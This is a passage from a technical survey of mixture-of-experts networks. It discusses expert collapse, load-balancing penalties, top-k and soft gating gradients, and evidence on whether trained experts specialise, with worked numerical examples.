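| FashionMNIST | 91.33% | 91.61% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.91% | 71.23% | No |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.75% | 36.74% | Yes |

The extra loss gave small gains on two collections and a small drop on one. The abstract claims a significant gain on CIFAR-10, but the paper's own test does not support that claim.

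The evidence that the remedy made the experts less redundant is weaker. Agarap and Azcarraga compared the experts' first-layer weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-100, they report that the similarity halved from 0.002 to 0.001 (shown as 0.20 and 0.10 because they multiply by 100). By this measure, the experts were already almost unrelated without the remedy. The measure can also miss redundancy, since two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order.

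Overfitting is close to the opposite of collapse. Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate it with three functions that multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8. A gate that can chain up to three of them can produce 19 different slopes. If the data scatter around a single straight line, the gate should use one slope throughout, but it can give every small group of points its own slope and so fit the noise. A gate that separates the inputs too little tends to collapse, and one that separates them too finely tends to overfit, a problem Rosenbaum and colleagues call the flexibility dilemma.

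### When unused experts do no harm

In the vowel experiments of 1991, all but two or three experts ended with almost no weight, and Jacobs and colleagues noted only that their system tends to use as few experts as possible. Nowlan and Hinton considered this an advantage. They reported that the final mixture very often had less than half of its original parameters in effective use, and they partly attributed the good results on new speakers to this pruning. They did not test this explanation, for example by training mixtures that were small from the start.

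Later researchers treat unused experts as a failure, mainly because their models and data differ. On the four vowels, eight experts were no more accurate than four, so the unused ones had nothing left to learn. With fewer than 1,500 recordings in the ten-vowel task, extra parameters also risked overfitting. Designers of large language models have far more data and add experts because they expect the model to need them. If the gate leaves most of them unused, the model performs like a small network but still needs enough memory to hold every expert.

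Uneven use also wastes time when the experts sit on separate processors. If eight processors hold one expert each and the layer receives a batch of 8,000 tokens, an even split gives each processor 1,000. If one expert gets 3,000, the layer takes about three times as long, because the next layer cannot start until the busiest processor has finished. This delay occurs even if the uneven split is the most accurate one.

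Comparing how well models fit the training data can help distinguish pruning from failure. Kirsch and colleagues found that their collapsed models reached a lower likelihood than models that used more modules, so the unused modules could have improved the fit. If a model with more active experts fits no better, the experts left unused in the smaller set were probably surplus.

### Preventing collapse without a penalty

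Kirsch and colleagues concluded from this result that collapse is a fault of the optimisation, and that a better procedure can prevent it without pushing the model to use its modules evenly. They report that their expectation-maximisation method, which starts each training case on a random path, does not collapse if the modules and gates take enough gradient steps between searches for better paths. On the Penn Treebank, the model still used all its modules at the end of training.

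The example with constant outputs suggests why this could work. If each expert starts with a random half of the cases and trains fully on them, both outputs end up close to 15, so the poor start at 2 no longer matters. By chance one will be slightly higher, say 15.2 against 14.9. The next reassignment gives the inputs with target 20 to the higher expert and those with target 10 to the lower one, and their outputs move to 20 and 10.

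The evidence comes from small networks. Kirsch and colleagues compared their method with a version of REINFORCE that had no balancing penalty, so the comparison can't show whether their method is better than adding such a penalty. Storing a path for every training case is also of little use if training goes through most of the text only once.

Rosenbaum and colleagues instead describe collapse as a local optimum, a state that no small change improves. The network reaches it because training one expert on everything is the quickest way to improve at first. They see overfitting as the opposite failure of the same flexible gate, so spreading the inputs more widely does not by itself produce a good division. When Kirsch and colleagues tested small photographs, the gates overfitted even though the training method was meant to keep many modules in use, which fits this concern. One remedy Rosenbaum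 and colleagues favour is to give the gate only a label, such as the name of the task. The gate then cannot single out small groups of inputs, but the designer needs suitable labels.

Another remedy adds a reward based on how often the gate has recently chosen a module. In earlier work, Rosenbaum and others rewarded the gate for choosing popular modules to encourage sharing between tasks, but this could lead to collapse. A later study reversed the sign, rewarding the gate for choosing less popular modules.

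### Penalties for uneven use

Designers of large models usually impose load balancing directly. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the sparse layer, adds two penalties to the training loss. The first penalizes unequal importance among experts, where an expert's importance is the sum of its gate weights over a batch. It equals a constant times the squared coefficient of variation of these sums, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. The penalty is zero if all experts have the same importance. If four experts have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.25 and the variance is 0.0675, so the squared coefficient is 1.08.

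Experts with equal importance can still receive very different numbers of inputs. An expert with a weight of 0.9 on 10 inputs has the same importance as one with a weight of 0.1 on 90 inputs. The second penalty therefore applies the same formula to the load, which is the number of inputs each expert receives. An exact count changes in jumps and has no useful derivative, so the penalty uses a smooth estimate based on each expert's probability of selection. In tests on one model design, a larger load penalty reduced the load on the busiest expert. Because the penalties take time to work, training also had to begin with nearly equal loads to avoid running out of memory.

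The Switch Transformer, a language model that runs one expert per token, replaced both penalties with a single one:

N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ.

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average gate weight of expert i over the batch. If four experts each have f and P equal to 0.25, the penalty is 4 × 4 × 0.0625 = 1. If f and P are both 0.7 for one expert and 0.1 for each of the other three, the penalty is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. Whenever fᵢ and Pᵢ are equal for every expert, the penalty equals one plus the squared coefficient of variation, here 1 + 1.08, so it measures the same imbalance as the importance penalty.

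Training can lower the penalty only through the gate weights, because fᵢ is a count. The penalty's derivative with respect to Pᵢ is Nfᵢ, which is 2.8 for the busy expert in the example and 0.4 for the others. Gradient descent therefore moves gate weight from the busy expert to the rest, even when the busy expert was the best choice, so the penalty can conflict with the main loss.

A penalty of 1 doesn't prove that the load is even. If the average gate weights are all 0.25, the penalty is 1 however the tokens are divided. An even load also doesn't mean that the gate spreads its weight evenly for each input, because both shares describe the whole batch. Xu and colleagues note that the totals can be balanced while the gate assigns each input almost entirely to one expert.

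Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, removed the penalty from the loss. Their method adds a bias to each expert's score when the gate selects experts. During training, it raises the bias of experts that receive too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that receive too many. The original scores still determine how much each selected expert contributes to the blend. Suppose two experts have scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and biases of −0.15 and 0. A gate that selects one expert compares 0.45 with 0.5 and picks the second, then weights its output by its original score of 0.5.

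The bias adds no gradient that competes with the main loss. But it changes which experts run on each token, and therefore which ones learn from it, so using the experts evenly may still conflict with the best division of the task.

### Does balancing prevent specialisation?

Some subtasks in real data are more common than others. Suppose one subtask makes up 70% of the tokens and three others make up 10% each. If each of four experts handled exactly one subtask, their shares would be 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the Switch penalty would be 2.08. Balancing the load would require spreading the common subtask across almost three experts and fitting the three rare ones into the remaining capacity.

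This is harmful only if the common subtask has no useful parts to divide or the rare subtasks interfere with one another. More experts make the constraint easier to satisfy. With 40 experts, for example, the common subtask could have 28 and each rare subtask four, and every expert would carry the same load.

A more serious problem comes from how developers measure balance. Training splits each batch across many processors, and each processor handles a micro-batch that may contain only a few texts. In *Demons in the Detail*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that common training software computes the penalty within each micro-batch and then averages the results. Suppose one micro-batch contains only computer code, another contains only literature, and each of two experts handles one subject. The penalty is 2 in each micro-batch, so the average is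 also 2, even though the load across both is even and would give a penalty of 1. Balancing within micro-batches therefore penalises specialisation by subject even when the subjects are equally common.

Their remedy is to count the tokens per expert over the whole batch. The processors only need to exchange one number for each expert. If there are too few processors to handle the batch at once, a buffer accumulates the counts over several rounds. Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes and measured perplexity on separate test texts, with these results:

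| Total parameters | Training tokens | Method | Balance over few texts | Balance over many texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Penalty | 8.167 (4 texts) | 8.038 (512 texts) |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Bias | 8.521 (4 texts) | 8.080 (512 texts) |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | Penalty | 7.347 (4 texts) | 7.198 (512 texts) |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | Penalty | 5.778 (16 texts) | 5.603 (512 texts) |
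| 43 billion | 120 billion | Penalty | 5.862 (8 texts) | 5.779 (128 texts) |

Balancing over more texts helped in every case, including with DeepSeek's bias. For the smallest model, the bias did much worse than the penalty when the count covered four texts, but the gap shrank from 0.354 to 0.042 when it covered 512. The 15-billion-parameter model also improved from 48.1% to 54.3% on a school mathematics test, although its score on a Chinese examination stayed about the same.

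A larger count is also less noisy, which could have explained the gain. To test this, Qiu and colleagues computed the loads from a random sample of the whole batch, with as many tokens as one micro-batch. The perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full count, so the variety of the texts accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

Switching earlier helped more, as one would expect from the feedback loop. In runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with balancing over two texts throughout and 7.199 with balancing over 512 throughout. Switching from two texts to 512 after 10,000 steps reduced perplexity only to 7.283, and switching after 50,000 steps reduced it only to 7.322. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate's choices had largely settled by then.

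The gate's choice of experts for each subject also changed. With balance over micro-batches, no expert received more than 15% of the selections for code, mathematics or English literature, whereas with balance over the whole batch, many experts exceeded 20% on mathematics. The gate selected many of the same experts for several kinds of Chinese text, and few of these for code. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they looked mainly at how often the gate selects each expert, so their results show that the experts receive more distinct inputs but not that they perform more distinct functions.

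So the objection holds for balancing over a few similar texts, but the experiments do not show that balancing in general prevents specialisation, because every model used some form of balancing. Weakening the micro-batch penalty barely changed the perplexity, which was 8.167 at the usual strength, 8.154 at half strength and 8.159 at an eighth.

Balancing over the whole batch slows training, because the load within a single micro-batch can now be uneven. For the largest model, a training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. Adding back a micro-batch penalty at 1% of the main penalty's strength reduced this to 1.59 seconds and raised the perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

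## Top-k and smooth gating in current models

Load balancing affects how many tokens each expert receives, but what an expert learns from a token depends on how the layer uses that expert's output. Most current language models use top-k gating, which blends the outputs of a few selected experts and leaves out the rest. The argument about the blend loss still applies within the selected group.

### One token through a sparse layer

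A transformer carries each token through the network as a list of numbers, the running representation. Each layer reads this list and adds something to it. A sparse layer does so in five steps:

1. The gate computes one score per expert, usually by multiplying the running representation by a matrix of learned weights.
2. In some designs, the gate adds random noise to the scores during training.
3. The gate selects the k experts with the highest scores.
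4. The gate rescales the weights of the selected experts so that they sum to one.
5. The layer runs the k experts, blends their outputs with these weights and adds the blend to the running representation.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. A softmax over all four gives weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer drops the last two experts and rescales the first two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. If qᵢ is the rescaled weight of expert i,

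qᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ),

where j runs over the selected experts only. The two forms are equal because the denominator of the full softmax cancels, so the softmax can come before or after the selection. The sum Σⱼ pⱼ, here 0.88, is the share of the original weight that the selected experts held. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) calls it the retained mass.

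According to *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025), a sigmoid can replace the softmax. The sigmoid turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so experts compete only during selection and rescaling. Other layers leave out the rescaling and would use 0.64 and 0.24 directly, which changes how the gate learns.

### The noisy gate of 2017

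In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google Brain selected experts by the noisy score

xᵢ + nᵢ log(1 + exp(vᵢ)),

where nᵢ is a random draw from a standard bell curve and vᵢ is a second learned score. The logarithm turns vᵢ into a positive number, which sets the amount of noise for that expert. Suppose two experts with scores of 1.0 and 0.8 compete for the last place, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The expert with the lower score then wins about 39% of the time. Without noise, it would never run on that token.

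The noise was meant to help with load balancing. It makes the selection random but, unlike Gumbel noise, does not reproduce the gate's probabilities. The layer still blends the outputs of the selected experts.

Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote both this paper and the 1991 paper that rejected the blend loss. But the 1991 losses compare each expert's output with a desired output, and the new layer sat inside a network, where there is none. Shazeer and colleagues compared language models that had between four and 4,096 experts, with four active at a time. All the models needed about 8 million multiplications and additions per word. The largest had a 24% lower perplexity on test data than models with similar computation and no additional experts.

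### Where the gate's gradient comes from

Let y be the blended output of the layer and g the derivative of the final loss with respect to y. *Router Drift Control* (2026) works out the derivatives for a fixed set of selected experts. For each selected expert they are

∂L/∂oᵢ = qᵢ g and ∂L/∂xᵢ = qᵢ g·(oᵢ − y).

For an unselected expert, both are zero. These are the derivatives of the blend loss again, restricted to the selected group.

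The score derivatives of the selected experts add up to zero because the weighted average of oᵢ − y is zero. One token's loss can therefore shift weight between selected experts, but it can't raise or lower the group's scores as a whole relative to those of the experts left out.

Suppose three experts would output 9, 14 and 10, the target is 10, and their scores are 2, 2 and 0. With k set to 2, the layer runs the first two and blends their outputs to 11.5. If the experts stay fixed and gradient descent adjusts the scores directly, the first score rises and the second falls until the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The scores are then about 2.69 and 1.31, the blend is exactly 10 and learning stops. The third expert would have output 10 from the start, but it never runs, so its score stays at 0.

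As with a random draw, a small change in the third score would not have changed the selection, so the derivative is zero. *GRIN* (2024) describes conventional training as treating the selection as a constant. The gate also cannot use the third expert's output, because the layer has not computed it.

If the layer skips the rescaling, the scores of unselected experts do receive a small gradient. Their scores appear in the denominator of the full softmax, so raising one reduces the weights of the selected experts. In the example, the two selected experts would have weights of 0.47 each and the layer would output about 10.8, which is slightly too high, so gradient descent would raise the third score. If the target were 12, the output would be too low and gradient descent would lower the third score, even if the third expert output exactly 12. *VER* (2025), a study of robot vision, describes such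 updates as weak and indirect, and notes that they do not depend on the outputs of the inactive experts. The layer may therefore never again select an expert that could reduce the loss.

The balancing penalty can also change the scores of unselected experts, but it depends on how heavily the experts are used, not how useful they would be. The parameters of an unselected expert receive no gradient from the token, although the expert can learn from other tokens in the batch.

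The gradients also link each expert to its part of the gate. A typical gate stores one list of weights per expert. To score an expert, it multiplies these weights by the token's representation and adds up the products. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) shows that the derivative for this list is a single number times the representation, and so is the derivative for the incoming weights of each hidden unit in the expert's first layer. Both sets of weights accumulate weighted sums of the same token representations, so the paper predicts that they will point in related directions. This is only a statistical tendency, because the single numbers can differ in size and sign.

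Some developers build a sparse model by upcycling, which, as *SpikingBrain* (2025) explains, starts every expert as a copy of the same part of a trained dense model. If all the selected experts give the same output, the term oᵢ − y in the gate's formula is zero, so with rescaled weights the gate learns nothing from the task at first. It can learn which experts to give more weight only after they become different, which they do because the untrained gate sends them different tokens.

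### The Switch layer

If the gate selected only one expert, rescaling would always give that expert a weight of 1. Changes in its score would then not affect the output, so the gate would get no gradient from the task. The 2017 gate therefore has to select at least two experts.

The Switch layer runs a single expert and avoids the problem by multiplying its output by the original softmax weight. If the gate selects expert i, the layer outputs pᵢoᵢ, and the derivative for the expert's score is

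∂L/∂xᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) g·oᵢ.

The gate thus learns only whether a larger share of this expert's output would lower the loss, not whether another expert would do better. Suppose the selected expert outputs 14, its weight is 0.7 and the target is 10. The layer outputs 9.8, which is slightly too low, so gradient descent raises the expert's score even though the expert's own output is wrong by 4. Because a Switch layer multiplies the expert's output by its gate weight, the expert learns to output 10 / 0.7, or about 14.3, at this weight rather than 10.

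### Which experts remain coupled

When the output is a single number and the loss is squared error, the cross term between two selected experts is 2qᵢqⱼ. In a hidden layer, the second derivative of the final loss with respect to the layer's output replaces the factor 2. In both cases, the cross term is zero unless the layer selected both experts.

A layer with 64 experts has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs of experts. If it selects eight for a token, 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs are coupled directly on that token, about 1.4% of the total. This makes top-k gating look almost free of coupling, but the pairs that remain are more strongly coupled. With equal weights, they compare as follows under squared error:

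| Experts in the blend | Coupled pairs | Cross term per pair | Sum over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.031 | 0.875 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 0.0005 | 0.984 |

The last column equals 1 − Σqᵢ² because the weights sum to one. Going from a blend of 64 experts to a blend of eight removes almost 99% of the pairs but only 11% of the summed cross terms, so the coupling is concentrated in a small group. Unequal weights lower the sum, which is close to zero for any k if one expert has nearly all the weight.

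The group also changes from token to token. If the gate picked eight of 64 experts at random, any given pair would be selected together on average once every 72 tokens. A real gate selects some pairs together far more often than others, so each expert is strongly coupled to those it is often selected with and hardly at all to the rest.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some indication of whether the selected experts depend on one another. After fine-tuning OLMoE on school mathematics, they let the gate choose between four and eight experts per token. A conventionally trained model used about five on average and solved 38.6% of the problems. The reported figure for conventional training with eight experts throughout is 45.9%, so the experts with lower gate scores contribute to the answers. But a model trained with a variable number of experts also solved fewer problems with about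 five (44.5%) than Zhao and colleagues' fixed-number version with eight (50.2%), so some of the loss may come from using less computation.

Selecting one expert per layer removes the coupling within a layer, but later layers still receive the combined representation. OLMoE adds the outputs of 128 selected experts, eight in each of its 16 layers, to each token's running representation. Only 448 of the 8,128 pairs of these experts are within the same layer. Even with one expert per layer, 120 pairs across layers would remain. In these pairs, the later expert's input depends on what the earlier one added, and the loss depends on both. If an early expert changes, the gate in a later layer may also select different experts.

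Unlike the full blend, top-k gating skips most experts for each token. But it averages the selected experts' outputs before the network measures the error, so it does not correct each expert based on that expert's own error, as the expected loss does. Without noise, it also never uses a lower-ranked set of experts, unlike the sampled selector.

### Small experts and shared experts

In *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), Damai Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek made two changes to this layer. First, they split each expert into several smaller ones and selected proportionally more of them. They argued that when there are few large experts, each has to absorb many unrelated kinds of knowledge. Smaller experts can each learn something narrower, and the gate can combine them more flexibly. Selecting two of 16 experts allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and selecting eight of 64 takes about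 the same amount of computation but allows more than 4.4 billion.

The second change was to add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the gate. Much of a language model's knowledge, such as basic grammar, is useful for almost any token. Without shared experts, several experts have to learn this same knowledge. A shared expert can learn it once so that the others can specialize.

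Splitting experts into smaller ones makes each expert's training signal depend more on the group, because each provides a smaller part of the output and has more partners. With two equally weighted experts, the cross terms in the blend sum to 0.5, and with eight they sum to 0.875. This is consistent with the argument for small experts, since a narrow expert can have a clear function and still be useful only in combination. But greater flexibility in combining experts does not make them more independent.

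A shared expert is coupled to every expert that the gate selects. Qwen1.5-MoE, the other model in Zhao and colleagues' tests, has four shared experts and 60 selectable ones per layer, and selects four of the 60 for each token. Of the 28 pairs among the eight experts that contribute to each output, 16 join a shared expert with a selected one and only six join two selected experts. This coupling may help the selected experts to differ from one another. They learn to supply what the shared experts leave out, and the same shared experts contribute on every token, while the other selected experts change.

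*Shortcut-connected Expert Parallelism for Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a simpler version, in which each token goes through one shared expert and one selected expert instead of two selected ones. With only one selected expert per token, there is no coupling between selected experts within the layer. *SpikingBrain* reports that earlier studies, including one by Dai and colleagues, suggest that combining shared experts with a few dense early layers improves stability and performance, but it gives no separate figure for the shared experts.

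### Gradients for experts that did not run

Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, gave the gate information about every expert without running them all. Their method, Default MoE, keeps a running average of each expert's past outputs. When the gate does not select an expert, this average stands in for its output:

y = Σᵢ pᵢ × (oᵢ if the gate selected expert i, otherwise its running average).

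At each training step, the method sets the average to β times its old value plus (1 − β) times the mean of the expert's new outputs, where β is between 0 and 1. The gate can then compare the selected expert's output with the average output of each of the others.

Panda and colleagues trained language models with 1.96 billion parameters, eight experts per layer and one active expert per token. After 320 billion tokens, Default MoE averaged 43.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 42.2 for ordinary top-k gating. Default MoE scored higher on all ten, but some of the differences are tiny and several scores are close to chance. On MathQA, for example, it scored 25.9 against 25.8, and guessing gives 20. The largest gain was on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. Default MoE scored 41.3 there, and top-k gating scored 38.8.

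Default MoE also needed about 9% fewer tokens to reach the same perplexity, but it processed 1.9% fewer tokens per second during training. In a model with 7.3 billion parameters, the slowdown was only 0.2%. The advantage held in models with 8 or 32 experts, of which up to four were active, but β needed careful tuning with 32 experts. The best values ranged from 0.65 to 0.999, depending on how many experts were active.

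The running average estimates an expert's mean output using only tokens for which the gate selected that expert, but it replaces the expert's output on tokens for which the gate did not. Panda and colleagues argue that the resulting error is zero on average, but this requires the expert's mean output to be the same for both groups, which becomes less likely the better the gate separates the tokens. The averages also bring back some coupling between experts. They are part of the layer's output, so the correction for the one expert that ran now depends on what the others usually produce.

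Default MoE has had mixed results in fine-tuning. In the DenseMixer project's runs on Qwen1.5-MoE, it scored lower than conventional training on mathematics (51.0 against 53.3), translation (24.0 against 30.0) and summaries (38.4 against 39.0), but higher on legal text (31.2 against 29.5) and code (33.2 against 32.8). These results do not refute the gains that Panda and colleagues found, because Default MoE was designed for pretraining, where the gate and the experts develop together.

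DenseMixer, which runs every expert during training, did better than conventional training on all five tasks. For example, it scored 30.8 on legal text and 41.0 on summaries, compared with 29.5 and 39.0 for conventional training. ProbMoE scored 34.4 and 44.4 on these two tasks. On code, every method left the model below the 38.8 it had scored before fine-tuning.

An older approach estimates the missing part of the gradient from the experts that did run. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (Liu, Gao and Chen, 2023) introduced SparseMixer, which adapts the midpoint method, a standard way to solve differential equations. On the Switch Transformer, it made training converge up to twice as fast. But Panda and colleagues report that its developers later noted that it lags behind ordinary top-k gating for the first 500 billion tokens, probably because of the noise it adds. In Panda and colleagues'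 own comparison, with two of eight experts active, Default MoE had a lower perplexity than SparseMixer throughout the first 10 billion tokens.

### Soft MoE

Some designs avoid the selection altogether. Soft MoE, which Joan Puigcerver and colleagues introduced for images, mixes the tokens before the experts process them. For an image, the tokens represent small patches. Chung, Malik and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Parameter Count*, describe the layer for the usual case, in which each expert processes one mixture:

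1. The gate computes a score sᵢⱼ for every token i and every expert j.
2. For each expert, a softmax over the tokens gives the mixing weights Dᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₜ exp(sₜⱼ), where t runs over all tokens.
3. Each expert processes a single input, the average of all tokens with its mixing weights.
4. For each token, a softmax over the experts gives the weights Cᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₑ exp(sᵢₑ), where e runs over all experts.
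5. The layer's output for a token is the blend of all the experts' outputs with these weights.

Suppose an image has two tokens with the values 1 and 3. If their scores for the first expert are 2 and 0, the mixing weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the expert receives the weighted average, 1.24. If their scores for the second expert are 0 and 2, it receives 2.76. Both experts therefore receive a blend rather than an actual token. The layer saves computation because each expert runs once per image, however many tokens there are. Every step is smooth, so all the experts and scores get a gradient. But each output blends all the experts, so every pair of experts is coupled.

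Soft MoE doesn't suit models that generate text in order, because they must predict each token from the preceding ones only. In Soft MoE, each expert's input is a mixture of all the tokens, including later ones. During training, the model could use the words it is supposed to predict, and during generation those words don't exist yet. A designer could compute a separate mixture from the preceding tokens at each position, but then every expert would have to run at every position, which would eliminate the saving in computation. Top-k gating avoids this problem because it selects experts for a token using only that token's own representation.

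Chung and colleagues proved that a Soft MoE layer with a single expert cannot approximate even a simple function of its input, the square root of the sum of all the squared values, however powerful the expert is. The expert receives only one weighted average of the tokens. If the gate gives larger values more weight, the tokens 0 and −100 produce almost the same average as 0 and −200, so the expert produces nearly the same output for both. The proof assumes that the expert's output cannot change arbitrarily fast with its input, which holds for any given neural network. The proof does not apply if the original tokens also bypass the layer or if the network first normalises them, as practical networks often do.

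### Specialised subsets in Soft MoE

If soft weights prevent specialisation, Soft MoE should show it clearly, because it mixes both the tokens and the experts' outputs. Chung and colleagues tested a particular kind of specialisation. They called a small subset of experts specialised to an image if those experts alone were enough to classify it correctly. On MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, they trained networks with 4, 8 and 16 experts, making each expert smaller as the number grew so that the total number of expert parameters stayed the same. With all the experts, each network classified about 97.5% of the test images correctly. They then kept only a quarter of the experts:

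| Experts | Experts kept | Possible subsets | Best subset for each image | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 94.7% | 46.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 28 | 99.9% | 52.0% |
| 16 | 4 | 1,820 | 100.0% | 58.9% |

The figures for the best subset exaggerate the specialisation. For each image, Chung and colleagues tried all 1,820 subsets and used the correct label to check whether any of them gave the right answer. With that many attempts, one can succeed by luck, and the resulting accuracy of 100% is higher than the whole network's 97.5%.

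Their second test is more convincing because it uses no labels. For each image, they add up each expert's weights Cᵢⱼ over all the tokens and keep the experts with the largest totals. On MNIST, keeping half the experts this way worked nearly as well as using the full set if the network had at least 64 experts, but worked poorly if it had eight or fewer. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the chosen subsets also did far better than random ones in a network of 513 million parameters. So the gate weights came to indicate which experts an image needed, although nothing in training required this, and were more reliable when there were many small experts.

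On CIFAR-100, random subsets of experts had decent accuracy, which suggests that many of those experts could replace one another. The chosen subsets still did better, by a margin too large to be chance.

These results contradict the strong claim that soft weights prevent specialisation. But they don't show that each expert has a distinct function, because a subset of experts can be enough to classify an image even if its members work only as a group. Chung and colleagues also tested only image classifiers and did not train comparable top-k networks, so their experiments can't show whether hard selection would have separated the experts more.

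Knowing which experts an image needs can also save time. In a larger network with eight experts per layer, running only a quarter of them cut the time spent in the Soft MoE layers from 21.5 to 10.0 milliseconds for a single image-sized input.

### Separating selection from contribution

In top-k gating, the same scores determine which experts run and how much each contributes. *DirMoE* (2026) argues that these are two decisions and gives the gate a separate mechanism for each:

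- For the selection, each expert gets its own switch, a number between 0 and 1. The gate adds random noise to the expert's score, divides by a temperature and applies a sigmoid. As the temperature falls during training, the switches move close to 0 or 1.
- For the contributions, the gate draws a set of shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to one. Experts that are switched on have a larger parameter in this distribution and so tend to get larger shares.

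Each expert's final weight is its switch times its share, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. A penalty on the squared difference between k and the sum of the switches keeps about k experts on.

The designer can also set the average total share m of the active experts. If k of n experts are active, with parameter a for each active expert and b for each inactive one,

m = ka / (ka + (n − k)b).

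For two active experts out of eight to have a total share of 90%, a must be 27 times b. Multiplying a and b by the same factor leaves m the same but changes how much the shares vary between draws.

All the steps are smooth, so gradients reach both parts of the gate. *DirMoE* separates the gate's two decisions, but the layer still outputs a weighted sum of the experts' outputs. The loss depends on that sum, so the active experts remain coupled.

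The tested models were small, with a base network of 185 million parameters, and were trained on about 30 billion tokens. DirMoE had the highest average accuracy on seven benchmarks, 41.1%, compared with 40.0% for ReMoE, 39.5% for Switch and 37.7% for Lory, a smooth design that gates whole segments of text. ReMoE sets each gate weight to its score, or to zero if the score is negative, so experts can drop out without a jump in the output.

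DirMoE's lead over ReMoE comes almost entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where DirMoE scored 61.5% and ReMoE scored 54.2%. On the other six benchmarks, both models average 37.7%. DirMoE's lead over Switch depends less on BoolQ and is still 1.3 percentage points without it.

*DirMoE* also reports better specialisation than an ordinary sparse model, based on how the gates distributed tokens from different kinds of text. This measures which inputs the experts received, not what they did with them. The ordinary model also had a load-balancing penalty and DirMoE did not, so the difference may come from the penalty rather than from separating selection from contribution.

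## Whether trained experts specialise

An expert can be specialised in its inputs, in the features it represents or in its function, meaning what the model can no longer do when that expert is removed. Many studies report only the inputs, because the cases the gate sends to each expert are easy to count. Experiments on small networks and on large language models show that an expert can have distinct inputs without distinct features or a distinct function.

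### Inputs, features and functions

Mutual information measures how closely the choice of expert depends on the category of the input:

I = Σ p(i, c) log [p(i, c) / (p(i) p(c))].

The sum runs over all experts i and categories c. Here p(i, c) is the share of cases that belong to category c and go to expert i, and p(i) and p(c) are the total shares for that expert and that category. If the gate's choice of expert doesn't depend on the category, I is zero. With two experts and two equally common categories, I reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when each expert receives all the cases from a different category. If each expert instead receives 80% of one category and 20% of the other, I is only about 0.19.

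To study features, researchers use a tuning analysis. They pass many inputs through one expert, including inputs that the gate would send to other experts, and look for properties shared by the inputs that produce the strongest output.

To test function, they use ablation, removing an expert and measuring how much the loss rises. A rise shows that the expert matters, but removing any other expert might have raised the loss just as much. An expert has a distinct function only if removing it raises the loss more than removing random experts does, and raises it much more for one category than for others. Ablation tests whether an expert is necessary, whereas Chung and colleagues, in their work on Soft MoE, tested whether a few experts were sufficient.

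Experts that receive different inputs do not necessarily perform different functions. Suppose the correct output is 10 for inputs of kind A and 20 for inputs of kind B, and two identical experts answer both kinds correctly. If the gate sends every A to the first expert and every B to the second, the mutual information between input kind and expert is at its maximum. But if the first expert is removed and the gate sends its inputs to the second, every answer is still correct and the loss stays at zero. Experts that rely on different features can also be interchangeable. One might recognise cats by their ears and another by their tails, and either could replace the other on pictures that show the whole cat.

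The result also depends on how the expert is removed. If the experimenter set the first expert's output to zero without redirecting its inputs, every answer for kind A would be wrong by 10. This tests whether the model needs the expert's contribution. To test whether another expert can supply that contribution, the experimenter has to redirect the inputs.

Such duplicates occur in practice. In *Independent Modular Networks*, Damirchi, Agostinelli and Jamshidi (2023) trained a network with five modules for the shapes of objects in images. There were only four shapes, and two modules both learned the cube.

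### A test with known rules

With real data, nobody knows the correct division into subtasks. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore generated data from known rules. Each case has a label c that names one of R equally likely rules. In the simplest version, the input also contains two random numbers, and each rule has its own pair of coefficients:

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

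The network must output y or, in a classification version, only the sign of y. Two other versions suit different kinds of network. In one, the rule determines which two tokens in a sequence a given token looks up and how it combines their values. In the other, the rule determines how each new input changes a running state.

Mittal and colleagues compared four models of roughly equal size:

- Single network: one network receives the numbers and the rule label.
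- Free gate: the gate can use both the numbers and the rule label.
- Rule-only gate: the gate receives only the rule label, so the numbers cannot distract it.
- Hand-assigned gate: each rule has its own expert, which gets a weight of 1 while all others get 0.

The gated models had as many experts as there were rules. All three blended their experts' outputs and were trained with the blend loss, which is the error of the combined output. With the hand-assigned gate, the blend contained only one expert's output, so this loss did not couple the experts.

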